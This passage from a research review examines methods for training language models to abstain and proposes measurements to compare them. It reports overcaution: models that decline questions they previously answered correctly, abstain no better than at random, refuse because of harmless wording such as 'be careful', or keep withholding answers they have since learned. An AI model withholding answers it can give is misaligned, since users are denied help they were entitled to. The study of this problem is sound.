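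Gao and colleagues found large losses in a more ordinary setting. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on Google queries and tested it on multiple-choice science questions. Before this training, it got 82% right. After R-Tuning, it declined 88% and got 10% right, so most of the questions it declined must have been ones it had previously got right. It got 72% right after training with the three-way reward and 80% after KARL, so the loss depends heavily on the method.

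A model can also learn to abstain without learning when to. Jha and colleagues fine-tuned Granite on random "I don't know" labels, then trained it with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining. It then declined 21% of medical questions and got 49% of the rest right, compared with 48% before training. It had given up almost the same proportion of its right answers as of its wrong ones, which is no better than abstaining at random.

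The wording of a prompt can trigger abstentions too. When Che and colleagues offered an untrained 7-billion-parameter model the option to abstain, it answered 51% of the questions it was able to answer, compared with 91% without the option. The same option lowered accuracy by only about two points for the two models in the study by Jha and colleagues, so the effect varies a lot. Sensitivity to wording can be useful. A prompt that described when to abstain improved results on *AbstentionBench*, and GracefulRL uses a single sentence to set the level of caution. But a user who writes "be careful" for some other reason may get unwanted refusals.

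### Abstentions that go out of date

An abstention that was right when the model learned it can become wrong later. Suppose a model learns to say "I don't know" to the moon question and then learns the geometry from other training. It may go on abstaining even though it could now answer "a full moon".

Training a model on fixed "I don't know" labels is likely to lose correct answers. KARL avoids fixed labels by checking the model's current attempts each time it trains on a question. But KARL can only detect an improvement if the model sometimes answers. If the model abstains 99.9% of the time, fewer than 1% of groups of eight attempts contain an answer, even if that answer would now always be right.

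The order of training therefore matters. When Gao and colleagues left out the stage in which the model is trained to answer, it answered 36.0% of the Google queries correctly by the end, compared with 42.7% when that stage took up half of training. This is indirect evidence that learning to abstain too early stops a model from improving. Che and colleagues' silent models provide more direct evidence, since they retained the right answers for thousands of updates without giving them. But those models could already produce the answers before they learned to abstain, and an experiment on stale abstention would have to teach the answers afterwards.

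### Measurements that would settle the dispute

Researchers would need each model's success rate on every test question with abstention switched off, both before and after training. A hundred attempts per question would be enough to sort questions into broad groups, such as under 5%, 5% to 50%, 50% to 75%, and above 75%. At a threshold of 75%, refusals are excessive in the top group and justified in the rest. Comparing the rates before and after training would also show whether the model had forgotten an answer or was only withholding it. Within the lowest group, researchers should separate questions where the model repeats the same wrong answer from those where its wrong answers vary. Otherwise, a method could score well because the model declines questions about obscure birthdays, where its errors vary, even if it still gives a consistent wrong answer such as "a new moon".

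The methods also need a fair comparison that uses the same starting model and questions, runs each method several times, and reports results at several penalties. KARL's ranking against the three-way reward changes with the penalty, so a single combined score can't show which is better. The comparison should include GracefulRL and confidence training with $\alpha$ above 1. Varying the share of reliably wrong questions in the training data would test the prediction that collapse begins when answering everything loses points on average.

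Two further tests would check whether abstention depends on a question's wording and whether it persists after the model has learned the answer. For the first, researchers could rephrase each question, or add a harmless "please be careful", and count how often the model switches between answering and abstaining. For the second, they could take questions the model has learned to decline and train it on texts that contain the answers, without showing it the questions again. An abstention is stale if the model then answers correctly when made to answer but still says "I don't know" when given the choice.

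Defenders would have a strong case if a method kept nearly all answers in the top group and declined most questions in the lowest, across several models and subjects. The critics would be right about the errors that matter most here if every method that declined the questions with self-consistent errors also declined many that the model reliably gets right. In that case, better optimisation alone wouldn't help.
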